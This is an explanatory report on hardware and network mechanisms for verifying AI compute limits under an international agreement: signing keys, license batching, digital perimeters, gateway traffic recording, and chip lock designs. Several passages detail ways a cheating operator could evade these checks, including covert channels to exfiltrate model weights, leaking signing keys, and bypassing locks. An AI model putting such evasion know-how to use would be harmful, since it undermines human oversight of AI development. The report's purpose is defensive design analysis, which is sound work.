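On February 23, 2022, intruders breached Nvidia's systems. Nvidia confirmed to Fox Business (*Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*) that they had taken employee credentials and proprietary information and had begun leaking it. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* reports that the leak exposed more than 70,000 employee email addresses and password hashes. The group responsible, Lapsus$, claimed to have a terabyte of data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the first 20 gigabytes it released included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Attackers could use the certificates to sign programs, which requires the matching private keys, so those must have leaked too.

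One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still accepted the older one for drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. Microsoft had decided in 2015 to keep allowing drivers with certificates from before July 29 of that year, so that old devices would continue to work. Within hours of one researcher's public warning about the leak, another found malware that carried Nvidia's signature. All the examples found by then used the older certificate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

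Lapsus$, the group behind the theft, had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, according to the US government Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board received no evidence that the group had ties to a state. Lapsus$ and similar groups often used stolen passwords or bribed insiders. Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week for access to several telephone companies, and a state that wanted a firmware key could offer much more.

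The stolen certificates were for Windows software, and none of these accounts reports that the thieves obtained the key for the firmware on Nvidia's chips. The theft is still relevant because chip licensing would also assume that the manufacturer keeps its signing keys secret and that expired keys are harmless, and both assumptions failed here. An expiry date protects a device only if the device enforces it, and Microsoft had a commercial reason not to make Windows do so. A chip manufacturer would face the same temptation if enforcing a new key meant disabling old chips that its customers still used.

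Microsoft took years to close the wider gap. Waxman (2026) reports in *Advancing Windows driver security* that Microsoft's old signing program required driver makers to guard their own private keys, which led to abuse and theft. Microsoft ended the program in 2021, and all its certificates have expired, but Windows continued to trust them in some cases. An update in April 2026 began to remove that trust on recent versions of Windows. Each computer starts in an evaluation mode, and the new rule does not take effect while the computer still uses drivers that the rule would block.

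Microsoft could revoke individual certificates sooner, but according to Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain*, this happens only after someone notices malware with the signature and alerts Microsoft. Malware spreads to other people's computers, where security companies can find it. But if the Prover used a stolen key to sign firmware for its own chips, nobody outside its data centers would come across that firmware.

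### Two billion licenses a day

The number of licenses could become a problem. Petrie (2025) considers a million chips with 1,000 locks each and two licenses per lock per day. That makes 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Over five years the total is 3.65 × 10^12. The paper gives 36 × 10^12, about ten times what these inputs produce. The lower total makes a repeated nonce even less likely, so the paper's conclusion on that point still holds.

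Storing this many records is manageable. At 100 bytes each, a day's licenses would take up 200 gigabytes, and the Verifier could receive them over a connection of about 19 megabits per second. Signing the licenses one at a time is harder to supervise. A secure module would have to update its permanent counter 23,000 times a second. If the counter used memory cells that wear out after 100,000 writes, a single cell would last less than five seconds.

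The issuer can avoid this by signing in batches. It collects requests for a while, arranges the licenses in a hash tree and signs only the root. Each lock then receives its own license, the signed root and the hashes that connect the two.

| What the issuer signs | Signatures per day | Signatures in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Every lock's license | 2 billion | 3.65 × 10^12 |
| One bundle per chip at each renewal | 2 million | 3.65 × 10^9 |
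| One root every ten minutes | 144 | 262,800 |
| One root every hour | 24 | 43,800 |

With hourly batches, the Verifier has to account for only 24 numbered signatures a day, few enough for people to oversee each one. Each batch would contain about 83 million licenses, and each proof would need 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. A chip with 1,000 locks would receive a little under a megabyte of proofs at each renewal. An isolated site with 10,000 chips would need less than 10 gigabytes, which a courier could carry on an ordinary drive. Each lock would need a circuit to calculate the hashes, which would make the lock larger.

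Batches also cause delays. After a restart erases its allowance, a chip could wait up to an hour for the next root. Ten-minute batches would shorten the wait but require six times as many signatures. The issuer could also sign a small extra batch for urgent requests, as long as it used the same counter and log.

The Verifier still has to read and correctly count the licenses beneath each root. A thousand licenses for the locks in one chip all cover the same work, so adding up their allowances would overstate that work a thousandfold. The log alone would not show which licenses belong to the same chip, because the random nonces do not identify it. If a chip needs all 1,000 locks open, the Verifier can divide the number of licenses by 1,000 to find the most chips they could have kept running. If a chip could do useful work with only half its locks open, the same licenses might support twice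 as many chips.

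## Digital perimeters around license issuers and data centers

A log and a counter account for the licenses that an issuer's secure module signs in the normal way, but they don't show whether anything else, such as a copy of the signing key, has left the building. To rule that out, the Verifier has to monitor the site's perimeter.

Harack and colleagues define a digital perimeter as a physical or digital boundary, or a mixture of the two, that data cannot cross in either direction without someone noticing. If the Prover runs the licensing system, a perimeter around it could help assure the Verifier that no license or key got out unnoticed. A perimeter around a data center limits what data could enter or leave during secret work, so it offers some protection even if a lock has failed and the chips are running without licenses.

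For every perimeter, inspectors must confirm that the equipment inside can communicate only through the monitored exits, guards must control who enters, and nobody may bring in extra hardware. A single hidden transmitter in a server rack could defeat any of the designs below.

### Four kinds of perimeter

The oldest design is the air gap, in which couriers replace network links. They carry files in and out on encrypted drives, and the decryption keys travel separately. The sender can encrypt each key for one particular machine, so a thief who took both the drive and the key still could not read the files. The Verifier gets a record of the deliveries and, at a license issuer, could also get a copy of every outgoing drive. Everything else about the site stays secret. Cutting the cables is easy, but radio waves, sound and staff can still carry data out. Harack and colleagues also think it is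 unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped site, because the monitoring equipment would have to send information out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes how engineers could tightly seal a site that runs AI models. They would divide it into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND concludes that such sites can be built today with proven technology, though they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access. The design is meant for an operator who wants to keep foreign spies from stealing a model, but a Verifier has to consider that the operator may want the site to leak.

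If the site needs ordinary network connections, the parties can put recording equipment on every link. The Prover keeps the full recording and gives the Verifier only hashes, which the Verifier can later use to check any part of the traffic. The parties can also nest the recorders, with one at each pod and another at the data center's gateway, so that a cheater would have to defeat at least two roots of trust. Harack and colleagues warn that the guarantees weaken drastically if an attacker can physically reach the equipment, and here the equipment is in the Prover's own building.

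Another option is enforced encryption, in which a gateway uses two keys, one from each party, to encrypt everything that leaves the perimeter. Neither party can read the output alone, so it matters much less who copies it. A newly trained model could travel in this form to a neutral site for checks, and the Prover could not use it until the Verifier handed over its decryption key. The Verifier can therefore block the use of the output without ever seeing its contents. This design depends on the gateway using the right keys and on no data bypassing it. It does not suit data centers that serve the public, because customers need answers they can read.

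The fourth design combines recording with enforced encryption. The Verifier receives hashes of all the traffic and also holds one of the keys. Anyone who copied a file despite the recorders could not read it. This is attractive for a data center that holds valuable models, but an issuer would gain little from the encryption, because licenses contain nothing that the Prover needs to hide from the Verifier, who is supposed to read them all.

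### A terabyte and 32 bytes

An issuer is easier to enclose than a data center in one respect, because very little data has to leave it and the Verifier can read all of that data. If the issuer signs hourly batches, machines outside the perimeter can build the hash trees. The signing module inside receives a 32-byte root each hour and returns a 64-byte signature, so about 1.5 kilobytes leave the perimeter each day.

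But the issuer's perimeter also has to be far tighter than a data center's. With common signature methods, a signature is 64 bytes and a private key is 32. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte, some 30 billion times the size of the key. The table shows how long it would take to leak each of these through a hidden channel, and how long it would take to leak 1,700 signatures, the minimum number of weekly licenses for a training run of 10^24 operations.

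| Speed of the hidden channel | One private key | One signature | 1,700 signatures | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a day | 6 hours | 12 hours | 2.4 years | 22 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 days | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 15 minutes | 250 years |

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya judges that holding hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit would be enough to keep a large model from leaving a data center, but a license issuer's key is small enough that it could still leak in less than a second.

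No realistic bandwidth limit can protect a 32-byte key. A staff member could even memorize it and walk out, since 24 common words can encode 32 bytes, as many Bitcoin wallet backups do. The perimeter is therefore only a second line of defense, behind a module that never releases the key. The parties should finish the perimeter before holding the key ceremony inside it, because the perimeter would be useless against a copy of the key made earlier.

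Even permitted traffic could carry hidden information. Some signature methods let the signer choose a random value for each signature, and a dishonest module could encode information in that choice. The parties could avoid this by choosing a method in which each message has exactly one valid signature.

Cankaya addresses a similar problem for a room where the Verifier's computers would examine samples of the Prover's confidential data, and where a leak of even a few bits could matter. Cankaya argues that the room might hold as few as three racks of equipment, so the parties could guard it more carefully than would be practical for a whole data center. An issuer's signing room could be even smaller.

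Leaked licenses do less damage than a leaked key, particularly if each license works only with a nonce from one chip. Otherwise, an insider could smuggle out a year's worth of licenses all at once for a hidden data center. If nonces are required, someone must sneak a nonce in from the hidden chip and a signed license back out at every renewal, which gives the Verifier another chance to notice each time.

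A thief who has the license-signing key can take it to the hidden chips and sign a license for each new nonce there, with no further trips across the perimeter. To prevent this, the chips would have to require something the thief lacks, such as the Verifier's signature on the license log.

Signing in batches makes a single leaked signature more valuable. The operator of a hidden site could arrange licenses for a million chips in a hash tree and sneak only its 32-byte root to the issuer. One 64-byte signature on that root would license all million chips. The best safeguard is the module's own counter, which would reveal the extra signature.

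### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for the perimeter around the chips. Its Secure Gateway Devices would record network traffic at sites with 100,000 AI chips or more. They would cover every link between the data center and the outside world, and the chips would have no other connection. A device usually sits just inside the point where the site decrypts internet traffic. Each party supplies some of the processors, and neither has to trust the other's.

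The process has five steps:

1. **Cleaning.** Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with some fields that the sender can fill in freely. A component called an active warden overwrites these fields so that nobody can hide a message in them. Some of the new values have to be unpredictable, but whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Each party therefore picks a number and commits to it with a hash, and both reveal their numbers only afterward. The device combines the two, so neither party controls the result.
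2. **Re-timing.** Pauses between packets can also carry a message, so the warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. **Hashing.** A processor that the Verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets in groups. It sends out only the hashes, over a separate optical fiber. A splitter, which is a simple glass component that divides the light, gives the Prover an identical copy. The Prover recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else is in the stream.
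4. **Timestamping.** Both parties record when each hash arrives.
5. **Checking.** At any later date, the Verifier can pick some of the hashes. The Prover looks up the inputs and outputs behind them and sends these to a secure facility, which runs the work again and checks that it gives the same hashes.

The Verifier needs to check only a small number of records. If the Prover has misreported 0.1 percent of them, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one misreported record, regardless of total traffic. A second round of the same size would cut the chance of missing them all from 4 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

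The Prover also needs to keep the contents of its traffic private from the Verifier. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically chooses from about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and read the Prover's traffic by matching the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

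The feasibility estimate for this design assumes 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every token is sent in its own 200-byte message, the data center sends 40 gigabytes a second, or 320 gigabits. Commercial equipment already handles links of 100 gigabits a second and more, and a site could use several devices. Each year, the Verifier would have to store up to 200 petabytes of hashes and the Prover up to 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the Prover's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. These figures are upper limits, and larger messages and hash groups could reduce them by orders of magnitude. The recording equipment should also be cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's upfront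 cost.

The device is still only a design. A Python simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the example data center. Purpose-built hardware should be much faster, and most of the parts have precedents. Researchers have built active wardens for 100-gigabit links, and the German stock exchange uses similar taps to timestamp trades. But nobody had demonstrated them all together in hardware when the paper appeared. According to the paper, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The paper also calls for security specialists to attack the design.

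### What can still get through

The warden can clean headers and timing, but it does not change the content of messages. A model's answers can differ slightly between runs because of small rounding differences in the chips. If the checking facility has to tolerate these differences, a dishonest operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips at full load, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

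This estimate is a worst case because it assumes that the Prover controls every answer the data center gives. Still, it means that a perimeter of this kind would not yet reliably contain a secretly trained model. Harack and colleagues similarly warn, in more general terms, that even a Verifier who could inspect all the data crossing a boundary would not know its full meaning. They do not consider a perimeter sufficient on its own if the Verifier needs very high certainty.

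The most promising remedy is to make the repeat run match the original exactly, so that the checker can reject any difference. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which makes a large model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. The Prover would also have to log details such as its software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has used this approach to reproduce the exact arithmetic of a model with 4 billion parameters, but that is far smaller than the models a treaty would cover, and the software is not yet efficient.

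If exact repetition works at full scale, the remaining channels are much narrower. For example, the Prover could pass a little information by faking hardware failures, which the Verifier cannot easily tell from real ones. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would yield about a kilobit a day, the slowest rate in the table above.

A kilobit is still enough for a short paragraph of compressed text. The device also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, because customers' questions can contain almost anything. The Prover could therefore train a forbidden model behind the perimeter, leave it there, send it questions and receive a brief answer each day. If the agreement limits training, the Prover would have violated it before any answer came out.

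Spot checks on the gateway's records might not reveal such a model, because work whose results stay inside leaves few records to check. The Verifier would also need to know whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. Cankaya and colleagues leave that to other methods.

One such method is to tap the links between the chips. Chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data, so a hidden run would be hard to keep off those links. Cankaya estimates that optical taps would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the data center's upfront cost, and expects them to record random samples because the full volume is too great. It is unclear whether the fastest optical links would still work after a splitter has diverted some of their light. Many of the shortest links use copper, which a splitter cannot tap.

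### Checking the work without trusting the chips

Cankaya's system overview argues that the Verifier may not need a lock or a license if it can record what goes in and out of the chips and then repeat a sample of the work. It advises researchers to put much less effort into AI chips that rival states could both trust, because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

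In Cankaya's system, both sides need to inspect and trust only simple analog parts, such as optical splitters and data diodes. For everything else, each party relies on its own computers and checks the other's. The room where the samples are examined would contain at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. Ordinary AI chips repeat the computation. They receive the inputs but not the Prover's claimed result, so a rigged chip could not copy it.

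Checking only a sample makes sense against the kind of cheater Cankaya has in mind, a state that wants to break the rules without being caught. Such a state has to evade detection every time it cheats, because the Verifier needs to catch it only once. The argument is weaker if the state needs to succeed only once, as it might if it needs just one secret training run.

This approach has three advantages over licensing. It has no master key, so nobody can defeat the whole system by stealing a 32-byte key. It can cover chips already in use, whereas new locks would take years to spread. It can also show what the chips were doing, which a count of licenses cannot.

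Repeating the work requires computing facilities that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Cankaya would avoid this problem by requiring three separate clusters to agree, but engineers have not yet tested the arrangement against determined attackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists another unsolved problem, confirming from the traffic between chips that a cluster did only the work its owner declared.

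The approach also shifts much of the required trust from the chips to the building. Someone has to monitor continuously who enters, what they touch, how the taps are wired and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. Cankaya recommends power-line filters and radio jamming, and notes that existing products for sealing secret facilities are not suited to mass production. Like licensing, the approach would not cover undeclared data centers.

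### Chips that leave the building

A tap is useful only while the chips are behind it. If the Prover loads 10,000 chips onto trucks, the Verifier will see the hashes stop and can raise the alarm, but the chips will work just as well at their new site. Chips with a lock like Petrie's would lose their allowance when unplugged and could not restart without another license.

The main thing licensing adds to a well-monitored site is the power to stop hardware remotely. This power covers stolen and smuggled chips, as well as chips that stay in place after the Prover expels the inspectors and cuts the taps. However, it works only if the Prover cannot issue licenses alone. Harack and colleagues note that if the Prover runs the licensing system, it can leave the agreement and keep full control of its hardware. Licensing would then help the Verifier count computation while the agreement lasted, but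 would not stop the chips from running afterward.

If the locks work, a tight supply of licenses could also prevent the Prover from training a secret model that never leaves the data center, because training would use up allowance even if no data crossed the perimeter. If some of the locks fail, the perimeter limits what the Prover could gain. The two protections are not fully independent, because a person left alone with a server rack might be able to tamper with a lock and install a transmitter on the same visit.

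Licensing may be harder to accept than a tap because a Verifier that controls licenses can shut down a rival's data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each use of it.

A lock is easiest to break after the chips have been moved to a hidden site, away from the guards, cameras and inspections at the original one. At the hidden site, the Prover's engineers can take as long as they like and destroy as many chips as they need to learn how the lock works. The perimeter and the taps don't cover that site, so the Verifier can rely only on the strength of the lock.

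## How a chip is made to stop without a license

At a hidden site, a chip's lock has to stop unlicensed work without relying on a shutdown signal, because the Prover could leave the chip disconnected and shield it from radio. Petrie therefore designed the 2025 lock as a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless someone keeps supplying licenses. Other proposals use the same principle but put the lock elsewhere: in the firmware of existing chips, in thousands of small circuits spread through a new chip, in a second processor sealed in with the chip, or at the entrance to a whole pod.

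### A firmware check on existing chips

A chip's owner can replace ordinary software, so a license check written as software would be easy to remove. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) concludes that trusted software can produce good evidence of what a chip has done but cannot stop its owner from running something else. Firmware is harder to replace because many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

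Petrie's 2024 design relies on this restriction. When the chip gets power, a security component checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and doesn't start the chip if the signature is wrong, a process called secure boot. The component also enforces the minimum version number, which it keeps in protected memory and can raise but never lower. This rollback protection stops the owner from returning to firmware that had no license check. The firmware starts to check licenses and meter the chip's work only after it passes the signature and version checks.

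Petrie believes that the H100 already has the necessary features. According to Nvidia's product brief, a security device authenticates the H100's firmware before the chip starts, with rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. Rollback protection needs memory that the owner can't rewrite, so Petrie infers, from the brief alone, that the H100 has some.

The manufacturer has to cooperate because nobody else can sign the firmware. This may not have to be the company that designed the main chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that each AI accelerator has components made by several companies, with their own firmware. The owners of chips already in use must also install the update. Petrie suggests that a government could compel them to, or make the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty.

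This is the fastest of the four designs to build. Petrie's rough guess was that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six.

Besides secret signing keys and flawless firmware releases, the design needs an accurate meter, so Petrie would have the chip compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagreed. The halt must also be impossible to skip, so designers should tie the check to operations the chip has to perform often.

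Secure boot also relies on the circuits that check the signature working correctly even when somebody physically interferes with them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that secure boot does not fully resist physical attack. A common defense is to repeat important steps and compare the results. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether existing secure boot technology is strong enough to protect licensing.

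### Thousands of small locks in a new chip

Petrie's 2025 design relies on thousands of small circuits, called "security blocks", rather than a single check. Each block also does a small part of the chip's ordinary work. One might add numbers, while another might send a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing its part of the work, and the whole computation goes wrong. Unlike the firmware design, this one has no central switch that turns the chip on.

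The blocks can be very small. Most of the space in each goes to the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as the H100, the share is:

**40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent**

Although the blocks are small, thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a faulty block could stop a licensed chip. Petrie proposes placing the blocks on signal paths that can tolerate extra delay and testing them as carefully as any other component.

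The number of blocks is the main defense against physical tampering. An attacker would have to alter most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. If each alteration independently had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the chip intact, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive the alteration of all 10,000 blocks. If altering half the blocks were enough, about one in 150 would survive. For a chip to have an even chance of surviving all 10,000 alterations, each would have to leave it intact 99.993 percent of the time.

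Having many blocks does not help if they all contain the same design error, so Petrie would mix different kinds, including some that should resist quantum computers and others that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the issuer. It would pick 50 of them at random, and a valid license would have to contain those 50. After a hundred licenses, someone who had kept every license would know at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take just over a year.

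The design also assumes that no useful computation can avoid the blocks, so auditors would have to check the layout to confirm that every path passes through several of them. It further assumes that attackers cannot easily edit circuits this small. Petrie notes that most common editing tools cannot resolve the features of the most advanced chips. A state might have better tools. Petrie also suggests putting the security circuits right next to the ordinary ones, so that an attempt to edit them might ruin the chip. Ansari sees it as a weakness that the blocks are exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie lists a secure enclosure as a possible extra defense.

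Nobody can add the blocks to a finished chip, so the leading chip designers would have to build them into a new generation. The Verifier would also need proof that the factory had followed the design.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The chip enclosure that Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025 is called flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". It leaves the AI chip largely unchanged and uses a separate "guarantee processor" to enforce the license. In the strongest version, this processor controls the only path for data and instructions to enter the chip. It can check for a license and, if there is none, cut off the data so that the chip has nothing to process.

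The enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and prevents anyone from physically bypassing the guarantee processor. If sensors detect a breach, a circuit erases the secret keys. It can also permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The Verifier then does not need to understand the AI chip, which may be too complex and secret for outsiders to examine. The guarantee processor could be small, with a published design that both sides can inspect. But Ansari points out that it is a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and having them vote. They acknowledge that extra processors might give a saboteur more ways to block legitimate work.

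Performance depends on where the processor sits. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighboring chips and 128 with the rest of the system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11 percent of the chip's capacity, compared with about 3 percent for traffic with neighboring chips and 0.5 percent for traffic with the rest of the system. A lock close to the chip's core is harder to bypass, but much more data has to pass through it. Keeping the memory inside the enclosure reduces the amount to encrypt.

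Manufacturers would ideally integrate the guarantee processor into new chips. For existing chips, Petrie and Aarne favor replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Amazon also uses its own network cards as a security boundary. But a lock on this card might only keep a chip out of large clusters, since the chip could still work with others in the same server. A card in a spare slot would be easier to install, but data would not have to pass through it, so it would be better suited to monitoring than to locking chips.

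The enclosure may be the hardest part. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though someone did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate.

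AI chips are also harder to seal than those devices because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air, liquid or heat through continuously. The tamper sensors need a battery to keep working while the chip is unplugged, and a false alarm could destroy a valuable chip. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be simpler to build. It might deter a Prover that expects inspections and fears exposure, but a Prover that had already left the agreement could ignore it.

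### One lock for a whole pod

Harack and colleagues think licensing usually makes more sense for pods than for single chips, because the models most in need of governance run on many chips at once. Nvidia already sells racks of 72 chips that work as one machine. Inspectors could check the contents of such a pod, seal it and monitor it, with all its data passing through a gateway machine. Harack and colleagues do not specify how the lock would stop the work, but the gateway might cut the pod's network connection or power when the license ran out.

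The data center operator could install this lock with the Verifier's inspectors present, and the chip designer might not have to do anything. The lock could therefore cover older chips, including ones whose manufacturer refused to help. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy because they do not have to fit closely around each type of chip.

But the chips inside the pod are ordinary chips, so someone who removed them could use them in another server without a license. Harack and colleagues warn that simple locks on pods or racks "might be easy to retool into other configurations". The lock is useful mainly while guards and sensors protect the pod, so it would do little to stop a Prover that had expelled the inspectors.

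Repairs are another problem. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a pod of 72 would have a 97.5 percent chance of at least one failure in its first year. After five years, about 16 of its chips would have failed. Either inspectors would have to attend every repair, or the owner would have to include spare chips and leave the pod sealed. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in Nvidia's racks than in Google's grid-like networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

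Defeating a pod lock also frees every chip in the pod, so an attacker who wants to free 10,000 chips in pods of 72 has to defeat only 139 locks.

### Copyable flaws and chip-by-chip attacks

Petrie's 2025 paper aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary is a secret project outside any government, with $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. That state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips and may know secret weaknesses in their cryptography.

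Either adversary would gain the most from finding a flaw that is easy to exploit on many chips. If a firmware mistake let an owner bypass the license check using software alone, the first success might take years, but repeating it on another chip would take almost no time or money. A physical attack takes time, skill and equipment for every chip, and probably ruins some of them.

The $1 billion project could spend at most $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. If a physical attack cost twice that per chip, the project could unlock only 5,000. If it instead spent the whole budget on finding a flaw that let it repeat the same attack on other chips, it could unlock 10,000 chips or a million for about the same price. A state might have far more money, but a slow physical attack would still delay it. If a workshop needed a day for each chip, 27 workshops would take about a year to unlock 10,000, giving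 the other side time to notice and respond.

Whether that delay is enough depends on the cap. At the realistic speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 operations but only three days to reach 10^24. Petrie's goal of protecting against the loss of 10,000 chips therefore suits a loose cap much better than a strict one.

If every chip held the same secret key, an attacker who physically extracted it from one chip could use it against all the others. Petrie's main design stores only public keys, which can't be used to forge licenses, and where a block needs a secret, Petrie would make it unique. Petrie and Aarne see a similar danger in enclosures that protect a chip by destroying the key to its firmware when someone breaks in. All chips of that type could use the same firmware, so one rogue employee at the manufacturer could give an attacker a copy of the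 firmware that worked on all of them.

All four designs could contain flaws that, once found on one chip, can be exploited on others. Firmware is the most exposed because the license check is a program running on a chip built mainly for speed. A guarantee processor or a pod's gateway also runs software, but engineers could keep it small and publish it for inspection. The embedded blocks put the check in circuits. Mixing different kinds of block makes it less likely that one mistake affects them all, but nobody can repair a flawed circuit once the chip is in use.

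Software is easier to fix, if the owner installs the new version. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each guarantee processor could require an update about every three months and stop the chip if it doesn't get one. The updates would eventually fix a flaw that the manufacturer knew about. But a Prover that found a flaw before the manufacturer did would have a strong reason to keep it secret until it wanted to break out.

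The Verifier's upper limit on how much work chips with failed locks could do therefore depends on which kind of failure is plausible. The Verifier can use the cost of a physical attack and the number of missing or damaged chips to estimate roughly how many chips the attack might unlock. If a copyable flaw is plausible, the limit must include the work of every chip that shares the design.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

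Nvidia has already tried to make its own hardware slow down for an unwanted use. In February 2021, Wuebbling's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, would be less efficient at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers. The software that controlled the card looked for signs of the mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, according to the press release reprinted by TechPowerUp (2021). TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported that the limit involved much more than that software.

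Nvidia disabled the first version itself by releasing control software without the limit. In May 2021 it introduced new cards with a revised version, and by August the mining company NiceHash could restore 70 percent of their mining performance. NiceHash later restored full mining performance on most of the affected cards, and a Polish testing site confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. NiceHash announced this on May 7, 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

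So the revised limit held completely for about three months at most, and partly for a year. The two newest cards had a third version of the limit, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon restored 90 percent of their performance too. Nvidia dropped the limit in version 522.25 of its software, according to Guru3D.

This failure was copyable because once NiceHash had found the solution, anyone with an affected card could download it. To attract customers, the company also announced its success, which a Prover would not do.

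The limiter is an imperfect comparison for licensing because it had to recognize mining from how the card was working, whereas a license check treats all work alike. Petrie therefore expected licensing to be simpler to implement. Nvidia's own mistake is more relevant. The cards accepted the faulty release because it was genuine, and a chip would likewise accept properly signed firmware if the manufacturer had accidentally left out the license check.

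### How soon locked chips could replace the others

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development after manufacturers start serious work. They allow one to four years for adding the hardware to all leading designs. Using Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, they then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to lose its value at the frontier. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

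The estimate assumes that companies keep buying new chips at the recent pace. An agreement to limit AI development might slow those purchases, and older chips would remain important for longer. Even after frontier developers had switched to newer chips, the older ones would still work, and enough of them together could exceed a strict cap.

| Place of the lock | What the Verifier must trust | Who must cooperate | Can it cover existing chips? | Time needed |
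|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Secure boot, protected memory and every signed release | Chip manufacturer and chip owners | Yes, if they have the right security features | Perhaps within a year |
| Embedded blocks | The chip's layout, its factory and the block designs | Chip designers and factories | No | Years to design, then years to replace older chips |
| Guarantee processor | The processor, its software and the enclosure | Chip manufacturer, or the network card's maker and the data center | Partly, with a replacement network card | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built in; probably less if added later |
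| Pod | The gateway, the seals and the people doing repairs | Data center operator and inspectors | Yes | Probably less than for sealing single chips |

The designs could be introduced in stages. Petrie would start with firmware and later move to locks built into the hardware, keeping the same license format so that the issuer would not have to change its system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it would take two to five years to develop a stricter scheme, in which chips run only workloads that a Verifier has individually approved. In the meantime, pod locks and firmware could cover existing chips, with the Verifier relying heavily on guards and inspections to make up for the weaknesses of these two designs.

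### What exists in late 2026

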